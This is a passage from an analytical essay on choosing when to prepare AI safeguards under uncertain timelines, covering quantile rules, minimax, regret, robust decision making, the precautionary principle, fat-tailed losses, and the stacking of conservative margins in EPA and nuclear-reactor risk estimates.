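The equation has another solution at 9.2 years, 1.40 standard deviations after the median. This date is worse than the dates around it, because the planner would have hurried somewhat and still be exposed to nearly all the risk.

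The solution at 0.8 years is only better than nearby dates, so she must also compare it with not hurrying. If her safeguards would be ready in 5 years at the ordinary pace, not hurrying leaves a 50 per cent chance of the 20-unit loss, an expected loss of 10 units, where one unit is the cost of hurrying by a year. Being ready in 0.8 years takes 4.2 units of hurrying and leaves an 8.1 per cent chance of the loss, or 1.6 units. The total is 5.8 units, so hurrying is better. If the ordinary pace would take 20 years, reaching the same date would take 19.2 units of hurrying, and the total of 20.8 would exceed the loss itself. She would break even if the ordinary pace took about 19 years.

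| Loss, in years of hurrying cost | Best readiness date | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Don't hurry | Depends on the ordinary pace |
| 10 | 2.7 years, if the ordinary pace would take less than about 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.8 years, if the ordinary pace would take less than about 19 | 8% |
| 30 | Now | 5% |
| 50 | 0.8 years ago | As low as she can make it |

Hurrying is never worthwhile if the loss is equivalent to less than about 7.5 years of hurrying, because even at the peak of the curve, a year of hurrying is a greater burden than the expected loss it removes. If the loss is equivalent to 30 years of hurrying, the planner should be ready now. A fourfold change in the size of the loss, which nobody can measure well, therefore takes her from not hurrying at all to hurrying as much as possible.

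The best date also depends on the spread of the forecast. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the median arrival is 9.0 years away, with a standard deviation of 5.4 years. For a loss equal to 20 years of hurrying, the best date is then 4.2 years away, at the 19th percentile, compared with the 8th percentile in the faster version. The straight-line rule would give the same percentile in both versions.

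Retailers use the same algebra to decide how much spare stock to keep. *Inventory Management* (Caplice, 2006), a set of lecture slides, gives one rule for shops that lose a fixed sum each time they run out and another for shops that lose a sum for each missing item. The per-item rule fixes the probability of running out. The fixed-sum rule has the same square root and logarithm as the calculation above. Under that rule, if the fixed sum is too small for the equation to have a solution, the manager keeps the least spare stock the company allows.

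One assumption deserves more suspicion than the arithmetic. The planner above pays for each year of hurrying whether or not AI arrives first, as she would if she had to outbid other employers for staff. If her only cost is maintaining finished safeguards until AI arrives, that cost stops on arrival, and the condition becomes

f(x) / (1 − F(x)) = h / L

If the loss is worth 20 years, the best date to be ready hardly changes, moving from 0.8 years to 0.6. But if the loss is worth 5 years, the planner should now be ready in 4.0 years, whereas before she should not have hurried at all. Before using either version, she should find out what she would give up by preparing early.

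### Where the method runs out

Someone has to supply the cost ratio, but nobody can defend a precise one for a catastrophe. The loss, L, should include only the harm that being ready would prevent. A common mistake is to enter the whole harm of the catastrophe. If a funder values a catastrophe at 20,000 years of hurrying cost but thinks her programme's safeguards would reduce its probability by one in a thousand, L is 20 years. She may be very unsure of that one-in-a-thousand figure, and the table above shows that being off by a factor of two in either direction would change her plan completely.

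Often the planner doesn't need a precise ratio, because she has only a few options. The two research directors can choose between doctoral students, who will be ready in five years, and experienced staff, who will be ready in fourteen months. In the invented forecast, the students' safeguards would on average be 1.2 years late and 1.2 years early, counting the years on each side as zero when the error is on the other. The experienced staff's would be 0.14 years late and 4.0 years early. With straight-line costs, the two plans are equally good when

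1.2a + 1.2b = 0.14a + 4.0b

which, before rounding, gives a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. If the plans cost the same to run and produce equally good safeguards, the directors only have to agree on whether a year unprepared is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a year of waiting. People who would never agree on whether the ratio is 10 or 1,000 can agree on that.

The author of a published forecast can't know every reader's costs of error. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) concedes that it is rarely evident which feature of a distribution a forecaster should report. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that a single forecast has so many uses that it is impractical to build a forecasting model with the same loss function that will be used to judge it. It also finds little evidence that doing so would change which forecasting methods perform best. That may be true when comparing methods for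 predicting sales, but the choice of loss function matters to a planner whose best date could be anywhere from now to nine years away depending on her costs.

It is better to publish the whole distribution and let each reader apply her own costs of error. Gneiting thinks forecasts should ideally take this form. Granger (1999) reaches a similar view in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, since forecasts based on the mean are optimal only in a very limited class of situations.

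Some plans require the whole distribution, even if only one person will use it. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and gets a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A planner with a single indivisible project has to choose a date. If she can instead split a budget across the periods, she needs the probabilities to decide how much to give each, because the best single date is little help with that.

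The method also depends on the accuracy of the part of the curve it uses, and the ends of the curve are usually the least reliable. Suppose the invented forecast's author decides that the requirement cannot be above 10^41 FLOP, the median of Cotra's evolution anchor. This removes only 0.13 per cent of the probability and hardly moves the median, but it lowers the mean in raw FLOP from 10^42.4 to 10^38.0. Almost the entire mean came from possibilities that the author might have included or left out without much thought.

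Low quantiles have a milder form of the same weakness. If the planner cuts off the part of the curve below the compute that developers already have, the best date at a ratio of 3 to 1 moves only from 3.0 to 3.3 years from now, but at 99 to 1 it moves from two years ago to three months from now. A planner with such a high ratio should start at once in either case, but she shouldn't present the date as a result of her forecast.

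## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

The quantile rule only works if the planner has a probability distribution she trusts. In practice she may have several, from experts who disagree. Ord's essay for Forethought contrasts two such experts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The milestones aren't identical, but if "almost certainly" means 95 per cent, Amodei gives only a 5 per cent chance to the years after 2030, where Erdil puts most of his probability.

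### The trouble with averaging

The obvious response is to average the forecasts, which Ord comes close to recommending. He argues that anyone who adopts a narrow forecast must assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are seeing less clearly, when about half the time they are seeing more clearly. He concludes that lasting disagreement calls for a broad distribution, and thinks a mixture of the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice for a planner. A mixture averages the probabilities that the experts give to each year, so it gives weight to both early and late dates.

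The planner still has to decide how much weight to give each expert, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose one expert expects transformative AI in 2029 and another in 2049, each with a standard deviation of one year. The median of the mixture is about 2031 if the first expert gets 51 per cent of the weight, and about 2047 if she gets 49 per cent. As Ord points out, real forecasts are much broader and overlap a good deal, so their median moves more smoothly. But transformative AI has not yet arrived, so the planner has no track record from which to set the weights.

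Expert opinion can also change faster than an organisation can change its plans. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts expected AI later than they had a year before, but opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates by the time he published it.

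Part of the disagreement comes from questions that can't be resolved by more averaging. One of the four that Wiblin considers most important is why AI does so much better on clean, well-specified tasks than on messy real-world work. Early dates look likely if skill at the first carries over to the second, and much less likely if it doesn't. A planner can average the two views, but only one of them will turn out to be correct.

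### One table of losses

The planner can sometimes choose well without settling the dispute. This example compares three plans for safety work across three possible arrival times, using invented numbers where higher is worse.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare in stages | 35 | 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 35 | 15 |
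| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 | 23.5 | 100 | 80 |

Preparing now costs 20 whenever AI arrives, because the planner pays for a full programme at once. Preparing in stages means starting with a small team and expanding it as evidence comes in. This costs less than preparing now if there is time to expand, but it leaves safeguards half finished if AI comes early. Waiting costs nothing if AI comes late but is disastrous if it comes early.

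The expected losses assume a 10 per cent chance of early arrival, with the rest split evenly between middle and late. For the staged plan, that gives

0.10 × 35 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 = 10.7

Let the chance of early arrival be p, with the rest still split evenly. The expected loss is 20 for preparing now, 8 + 27p for stages and 15 + 85p for waiting. Stages always beat waiting, and preparing now beats stages only when p is above 12/27, or about 44 per cent. Two experts who put p at 5 and 40 per cent should therefore both choose stages, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

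Some real disagreements do cross that line. Suppose "early" means within five years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by then. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the host reads out a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives a 50 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. With these figures, the staged plan has an expected loss of 13.4 on Ord's view and 21.5 on Greenblatt's. Ord should prefer stages by a wide margin, while Greenblatt should slightly prefer preparing now. A planner who averaged the two would prepare now only if she gave Greenblatt more than about 81 per cent of the weight. (His milestone would probably come before Ord's, so his figure for transformative AI itself may be lower.)

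Waiting can win, but only if late arrival is much more likely than the table assumes. It has a lower expected loss than stages when

65 × P(early) + 20 × P(middle) < 6 × P(late)

Waiting can't be justified if the chance of early arrival is above about 8.5 per cent, even if middle arrival is impossible. So anyone defending waiting has to argue that early arrival is quite unlikely, not just that late arrival is more likely.

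### Guarding against the worst case

A planner who trusts none of the probabilities can ignore them and choose the plan whose worst possible loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule, which is usually called minimax. Here she would prepare now, because her loss from that plan can never exceed 20.

This protects her from relying on a bad forecast, but it can lead to absurd choices. If everyone agreed that early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance, the staged plan would have an expected loss of about 8, but under the worst-case rule she would still spend 20. The rule's result also depends on which scenarios she lists. If she adds one in which AI arrives tomorrow and every plan loses 100, all three plans have the same worst loss, and she can no longer use the rule to choose among them.

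A less drastic rule lets her use the probabilities without choosing among them. She takes a set of distributions she considers credible, finds the highest expected loss each plan has under any of them, and chooses the plan for which this figure is lowest. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave this rule its mathematical foundation. They worked with gains rather than losses, so their planner maximises the lowest expected utility:

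J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is a plan, u says how good each outcome is, and C is the set of distributions.

An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg (1961) helps explain why anyone would choose this way. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known mix. No single probability for the unknown urn can justify this preference, because if red has less than an even chance there, black must have more. But if someone thinks the share of red could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of winning a bet on either colour could be as low as 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the known urn.

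Gilboa and Schmeidler show that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, a random mixture of two equally good plans is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's case, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives exactly an even chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Under another axiom, mixing the same guaranteed outcome into two plans never changes which plan is better. Ordinary expected-utility theory requires this for any outcome, guaranteed or not, and Ellsberg's gamblers violate that stronger requirement.

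The theorem derives the set C from a person's preferences, so using a list of experts' forecasts as C is an extra assumption, and the theorem gives no rule for which forecasts to include. In the example, if the credible chances of early arrival run from 20 to 50 per cent, the highest expected loss is 21.5 for the staged plan and 20 for preparing now, so the planner should prepare now. If they stop at 40 per cent, the staged plan's highest expected loss is 18.8 and it becomes the better choice. The decision therefore depends on whether she includes the most alarmed forecaster, whose estimate the others could have outweighed if she had averaged the forecasts.

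The rule is the same as minimising expected loss when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as Wald's rule when the set contains every possible distribution, including certainty of early arrival. A planner can use the rule to express how much she distrusts the forecasts, provided she decides which distributions are credible before she sees which plan it selects.

### Choosing the smallest regret

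Wald's rule leaves out what the planner gives up by being careful. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, Savage (1951) proposed comparing regrets instead. The regret of a plan in a given scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that scenario.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Prepare in stages | 15 | 0 | 6 |
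| Wait | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Under this rule the planner chooses to prepare in stages, which has a largest regret of 15. Preparing now has a largest regret of 20, the amount she would waste if AI came late. The rule still uses no probabilities, but it counts the waste from unnecessary preparation, which Wald's rule usually doesn't.

The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that, under minimax regret, adding an option the planner rejects can change her choice among the others. Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore influence the result. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that halts all the organisation's other work and loses 5 if AI comes early but 60 otherwise. Nobody wants it, and its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the best possible loss in the early scenario from 20 to 5, which raises the staged plan's largest regret from 15 to 30. The largest regret from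 preparing now is still 20, so under this rule, the planner should switch from the staged plan to preparing now.

Ord objects to regret for a different reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines writing a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He would feel terrible if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting it. But he puts the chance of that at only about 20 per cent, so the book keeps roughly 80 per cent of its expected value, and it could easily be worth ten times as much as a quicker project. He thinks people give up such projects because they ask "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?", a test he says no textbook on rationality recommends.

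Savage's textbook rule differs from the habit Ord describes. Someone who fears feeling like a chump thinks only about the regret of having started the book, while Savage's rule also counts the regret of never having written it. Suppose the quick project is worth 1 no matter when AI arrives, and the book is worth V if AI takes more than five years and nothing otherwise. The book's largest regret is 1 and the quick project's is V − 1, so Savage's rule favours the book whenever V is above 2. At Ord's tenfold value, the rule favours the book, as Ord does.

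The two rules disagree when V is between 1.25 and 2. The book then has the higher expected value, because 0.8V is more than 1, but the quick project has the smaller maximum regret. Savage's rule can also favour the book too readily. With a 95 per cent chance of AI arriving within five years, a book worth 10 would have an expected value of only 0.5, and the rule would still select it. Ord is right that a planner shouldn't replace probabilities with regret when she has usable ones. But his argument depends on his 20 per cent estimate, and a planner might use the regret rule because she doesn't trust any such figure.

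### Looking for a plan that survives many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. It is meant for problems where people can't agree on the probabilities, on the model that links actions to results, or on how to value the results. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described it at length in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to address that weakness, and test it again.

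Suppose our planner considers any loss above 40 unacceptable. The staged plan stays within that limit in all three scenarios, so she looks for assumptions that would make it fail. Its loss of 35 under early arrival depends on her being able to expand the team quickly when warning signs appear. If she cannot hire experienced researchers by then, the loss might be 80. With a 10 per cent chance of early arrival, the staged plan would still have the lowest expected loss, 15.2, but its loss under early arrival would exceed her limit, and its largest regret would rise from 15 to 60.

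She could then change the plan, for example by paying researchers a retainer now if they promise to join at short notice. If this costs 2 in every scenario and the researchers keep their promise, the staged plan's losses become 37, 12 and 8. The plan is back within her limit, and its largest regret is 17. She would not have found the retainer by using the earlier rules, because they are only for choosing among the plans on the list.

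Ord's example of a town beside a volcano is similar. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the mayor only plans an evacuation, she wastes time the town could have used to build the earthworks. She can do both without finding out which experts are right.

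Robust decision making still requires judgement about probabilities. Somebody has to decide which futures to test and what loss is acceptable. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures has a 90 per cent chance of success only if the futures are equally likely. An analyst who adds a hundred futures in which transformative AI arrives early will make any plan that assumes late arrival look worse. The method is most useful for finding weaknesses that the planner can fix easily, and least useful when every available plan fails badly in at least one future.

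### The precautionary principle

Environmental law addresses disputed probabilities with the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions of the principle would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

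Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. Banning a technology also carries risks, such as leaving diseases uncured that it would have cured, so the principle rules out both the technology and the ban. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. The earlier worry that AI safety might draw money away from nuclear disarmament is an objection of this kind.

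The table shows when this happens. Suppose the principle forbids any plan that could credibly lose at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 50, it rules out only waiting. If it is 30, it also rules out stages, leaving only preparing now. If it is 15, it forbids all three plans, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. So his objection is decisive against a principle that treats every serious harm as intolerable, but it doesn't apply to one that treats harms as intolerable only when they are much worse than the cost of the precautions.

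The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrow version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He adapts John Rawls's conditions for using the worst-case rule. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so an opponent can't win the argument by inventing one.

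For the choices in the table, these conditions give a good case against waiting if a loss of 100 is unacceptable, but a much weaker case for preparing now rather than in stages. The staged plan would save 10 if AI comes in the middle period and 14 if it comes late. A funder with other urgent causes will care about those savings, and she may find a loss of 35 painful but bearable.

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle must state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is required, and what precaution to take. It must also be consistent, meaning that the same standard of harm and evidence must not rule out the precaution itself. The planner should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test. With a limit of 15 in the table, every plan fails, so she has to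 set a less demanding limit. With a limit of 50, both kinds of preparation pass, and preparing in stages is cheaper unless AI comes early.

Steel also defends the more general requirement that a decision rule shouldn't let scientific uncertainty become a reason for doing nothing. Ord argues for much the same requirement in his essay for Forethought. He expects that some ministers, when they hear that the experts disagree, will adopt whichever date they find convenient. He compares them to a mayor who learns of a 20 per cent chance that the volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the experts to agree would be no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world. This part of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute, and accepting it doesn't require accepting the worst-case rule.

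### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The largest loss in the table is 100, but the real loss from unprepared arrival could be far larger, and nobody knows by how much. Suppose a loss of 100 has a 10 per cent chance and each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely. A loss of 1,000 then has a 2 per cent chance and a loss of 10,000 has a 0.4 per cent chance. Their contributions to the expected loss are

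10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + …

which grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a twentieth as likely, the contributions would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and would add up to 20. Statisticians say that the first distribution has a heavy, or fat, tail.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that because scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the probability of warming falls only slowly as the warming gets more extreme. He combined this with a standard assumption that welfare losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and under a cost-benefit analysis, people should give up almost everything they have for a little more safety. Weitzman didn't recommend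 that. He called the result the dismal theorem and used it to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analyses of climate change depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that nobody can check.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, namely a sufficiently heavy tail and a welfare function that falls without limit. Robert Pindyck objected that losses surely have some maximum. Once an analyst sets that maximum, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

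Setting a maximum loss makes the calculation possible, but the result is unreliable because it depends mostly on the choice of maximum. In the example, a maximum of one million gives a total of 310, while a maximum of one billion gives 2,550. For human extinction, the maximum depends on whether one counts only the people alive today or also everyone who might live later, which is an ethical question that forecasting can't answer.

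Very small probabilities cause a related problem. If a stranger promises to save a trillion lives in return for someone's wallet, even a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest gives an expected benefit of a thousand lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people think it is sensible to keep the wallet. One way to justify that is to ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in a million. A planner who does this should apply the cut-off to the total probability of disaster, because a one-in-100,000 risk could consist of a hundred separate risks of one in ten million, and she would ignore them all if she checked them individually.

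The probabilities of early AI in this debate are not tiny, although critics sometimes dismiss concern about it as a case of Pascal's mugging. Ord, who is not an extremist about early dates, gives a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. The objection applies better to estimates of how much difference a particular programme would make. The one-in-a-thousand reduction in the previous section's example isn't absurdly small, since people fasten seat belts against much smaller risks. But the case for seat belts rests on decades of accident data. A funder who cannot say why her figure is one in a thousand rather than one in a million, or whether the programme might make things worse, has little reason to trust an expected value calculated from that figure.

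### When a laboratory "cannot rule out" danger

AI companies already have a rule for acting on the cautious end of an estimate. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy at the time required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

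The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper from earlier that year, gives an idea of the drawbacks of classifiers. The version its researchers considered practical refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. These drawbacks affect users whether or not the model is dangerous, and biologists with legitimate questions probably get more of the refusals than anyone else.

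Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on a probability that "cannot rule out" leaves unstated. Let c be the cost of the safeguards, L the harm if the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, and e the share of that harm they would prevent. Applying them reduces the expected loss when

P(dangerous) > c / (e × L)

Suppose the harm would be 100, and safeguards costing 1 would prevent half of it. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. Withholding the model altogether, at a cost of 40, would prevent all the harm, but is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent. The same wording could therefore be a sensible trigger for using classifiers but a poor one for cancelling a release.

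The rule gives companies a useful incentive to test well, because they have to pay for safeguards until they can rule the danger out. If safeguards applied only once tests had proved a model dangerous, a company could avoid them by testing badly. The rule also gives companies a reason to call weak evidence conclusive, so outsiders need to see the tests.

The rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once a company can't rule out a danger for any new model, it will apply the safeguards every time, and the rule will no longer distinguish a model with a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous from one with a 60 per cent chance. For decisions that cost more than adding a classifier, the company would have to estimate that chance and publish it.

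## Adding a safety margin once, and openly

A forecaster has to combine several uncertain inputs to estimate how much computing power transformative AI will need, and she can choose a cautious value for each. Each safety margin may look modest, but the margins multiply, so the final estimate can be far more extreme than she intended, and her readers can't tell how extreme.

### How margins multiply

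Suppose she multiplies four factors: the size of a model comparable to the brain, the number of training examples it needs, the length of the tasks it practises, and a correction for how efficiently machines match biology. Assume the four are independent and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s. When factors multiply, their logarithms add, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of factors. For four factors it is 2s. The 95th percentile of each factor lies 1.645s above its median, so setting all four there puts the product this far above its own median:

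(4 × 1.645s) / 2s = 3.29 standard deviations

She accepted one chance in 20 that each input was too low, which left one chance in 2,000 that the total was too low. Her total was therefore at the 99.95th percentile.

If the invented forecast were the product of four equal factors, each would have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and so a 95th percentile about 300 times its median. The table compares the stacked figures with the true percentiles, assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year.

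| Figure | Requirement (FLOP) | When effective compute reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors at the 5th percentile | 10^22.1 | 4.9 years ago |
| True 5th percentile | 10^27.1 | Within a month |
| Median | 10^32 | In 5.0 years |
| True 95th percentile | 10^36.9 | In 9.9 years |
| All four factors at the 95th percentile | 10^41.9 | In 14.9 years |

The highest figure is more than all the computation that Cotra attributes to animal brains since the first neurons. Developers passed the lowest figure almost five years ago without building transformative AI, so a safety planner who combined low inputs would see that something was wrong. A planner who combined high inputs would have no similar way to notice a mistake, because nobody can check a requirement that developers haven't reached.

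Real factors differ in spread and are not independent. Task length has by far the widest spread in Cotra's model, and stacking exaggerates less when one factor dominates. If task length had three times the spread of each other factor, the stacked figure would be at the 99.8th percentile. Some of her factors also rise together, such as model size and the number of examples. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the stacked figure would be at the 98th percentile.

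Other links between the inputs make stacking conservative estimates worse. If developers respond to slow hardware progress by working harder on software, as Karnofsky expects, slow progress in both is less likely than if the two were independent.

The forecaster can avoid these problems by not adding a margin to each input. She gives each factor a distribution, accounting for correlations between factors, then draws a random value for each, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. She or her reader can then add the margin once, by choosing the percentile of the results that suits the decision.

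### How cautious were the cancer estimates?

In the 1980s, environmental regulators argued about adding caution at several steps of the same risk estimate. To estimate the cancer risk from a chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combined estimates of emissions, exposure and potency, and usually chose cautious assumptions for each.

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that an analyst who doubles the expected value of each of five factors overstates the risk by a factor of 32. They cite a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which two plausible values for each of three factors gave estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. Standard procedure would have been to use the most cautious value for each.

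They thought the worst effect was on priorities, because analysts exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is really twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If a regulator bans B and manufacturers switch to A, more people will get cancer.

Something similar nearly happened in 1985, when the EPA proposed a sharp cut in the lead content of petrol. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers whose exposure was more than a thousand times the public's. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had documented near current exposures, and it estimated deaths from heart disease only for white men aged 40 to 59. The cut went ahead, partly because benzene looked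 less dangerous than lead even when its risk was estimated cautiously. A funder comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention could make the same mistake if the AI forecaster had combined several inputs that each favoured an early date and the pandemic forecaster had not leaned towards caution in the same way.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to attach probabilities to their estimates and officials to use the weighted average. If a risk has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of being 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000. An agency that used the cautious figure of 1 in 10,000 would overstate the risk about fivefold.

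Finkel replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that critics had exaggerated the effect of stacking. Some of them multiplied the 5 per cent chances together, which gives the chance that every factor is too low. But the total can also be too low when one factor is much too low and the others are about right. This table compares the critics' shortcut with the correct calculation for independent factors of equal spread.

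| Number of factors, each at its 95th percentile | Chance that the total is too low, by the shortcut | Actual chance | Percentile to use for each factor to get the 95th overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 | 88th |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 460 | 83rd |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 79th |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 8,500 | 77th |

Finkel overstates the shortcut's error because he compares its result for five factors with the actual chance for three. But his correction is right, and even with it the stacked estimates are very cautious.

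Finkel's better argument is that many estimates weren't cautious to begin with. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency nine times lower than the one calculated from low doses. Analysts also left out factors such as the chemicals people inhale in the shower and differences in their susceptibility to cancer. He thought cautious assumptions elsewhere might make up for these omissions, but found it unsatisfying to reach a reasonable answer through several wrong ones.

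Cotra left her evolution anchor high to cover computation she might have missed, so a reader who learns of a new omission can't tell whether the anchor already allows for it.

Finkel also observes that a high percentile can be lower than the average when uncertainty is wide. In the invented forecast, the average requirement in raw FLOP is higher than even the stacked figure. This is a good defence of a cautious cancer estimate, because the average number of deaths matters to a regulator, but it doesn't help a compute forecaster. Being years early or late is what hurts a planner, and the average date in the same forecast is only five years away.

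The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) includes two case studies that reached opposite conclusions about how cautious the EPA's risk estimates were. In one, the EPA put the risk to the most exposed person at about 0.1, while the study's own "reasonable worst case" was 0.0015. In the other, which examined a coal-fired power plant, the EPA's figure was meant to be cautious but was only at the 83rd percentile. The true 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, and there was about a 1 per cent chance that the EPA's figure was too low by more than a factor of ten. The committee warned that the first study had compared incompatible models, so nobody could say what percentile its figures represented. It advised that officials should decide how cautious to be, which they can't do unless analysts calculate the uncertainty.

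The committee could not agree on whether analysts should favour cautious assumptions when the science is unclear. One member argued for them in an appendix, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. A traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take no time or 20 minutes will allow 20 minutes, because missing a flight is worse than waiting. In another National Academies appendix, the opposing members wrote that debating which cautious assumption to use is a poor substitute for research that would reduce the uncertainty.

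The airport example supports having a margin, but it doesn't show that the analyst should add it. The traveller knows how bad it would be for her to miss the flight. If the taxi company has quietly added 20 minutes to its estimate and she adds another 20, she will have a 40-minute margin when she wanted only 20.

### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor model

Nuclear engineers use computer models to show that a reactor would survive an accident, such as a loss of cooling water. Traditionally, they choose pessimistic models and inputs and check that the result stays within a safety limit. The result is presumably at a very high percentile, but nobody knows which one, as Mendizábal Sanz (2024) explains in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*. Setting every input to its worst value also doesn't always produce the worst accident, because inputs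 can interact in unexpected ways, so engineers may add further margin.

In the late 1980s, US regulators began to let operators use a realistic model instead of the pessimistic method, provided they also calculated the uncertainty in its results. The operator can then state which percentile its estimate falls at, which is unknown under the pessimistic method. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes one criterion, which requires at least a 95 per cent probability that the metal cladding around the fuel stays below 1,200 °C.

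Engineers then have to estimate the 95th percentile of the temperature without running a slow model thousands of times. They draw the uncertain inputs at random for each run and take the highest temperature from the whole set. That temperature is too low to serve as a bound only if every run came out below the true 95th percentile. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, so for N independent runs the chance is

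0.95^N

The chance that every run falls below the true 95th percentile is 5.1 per cent with 58 runs and 4.85 per cent with 59. After 59 runs, engineers can be at least 95 per cent confident that the highest result is above the true 95th percentile. The first 95 per cent is their confidence in the sampling, and the second is the share of the temperature distribution that the bound should cover. The rule comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks and works for any continuous distribution and any number of uncertain inputs.

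The method adds its own margin, because the highest of 59 results is usually well above the 95th percentile. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested it on a bell curve whose 95th percentile is 1.645 and got an estimate of 2.313, about 41 per cent too high. Engineers who can do more runs can use the second highest of 93 results or the third highest of 124. Both give the same 95 per cent confidence, but the expected percentile of the result falls from 98.3 with 59 runs to 97.9 with 93 and 97.6 with 124.

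A compute forecaster can copy part of this approach by replacing pessimistic inputs with realistic distributions and stating the percentile of the result. She doesn't need the 59-run rule, because her model only multiplies four numbers and she can run it as often as she likes.

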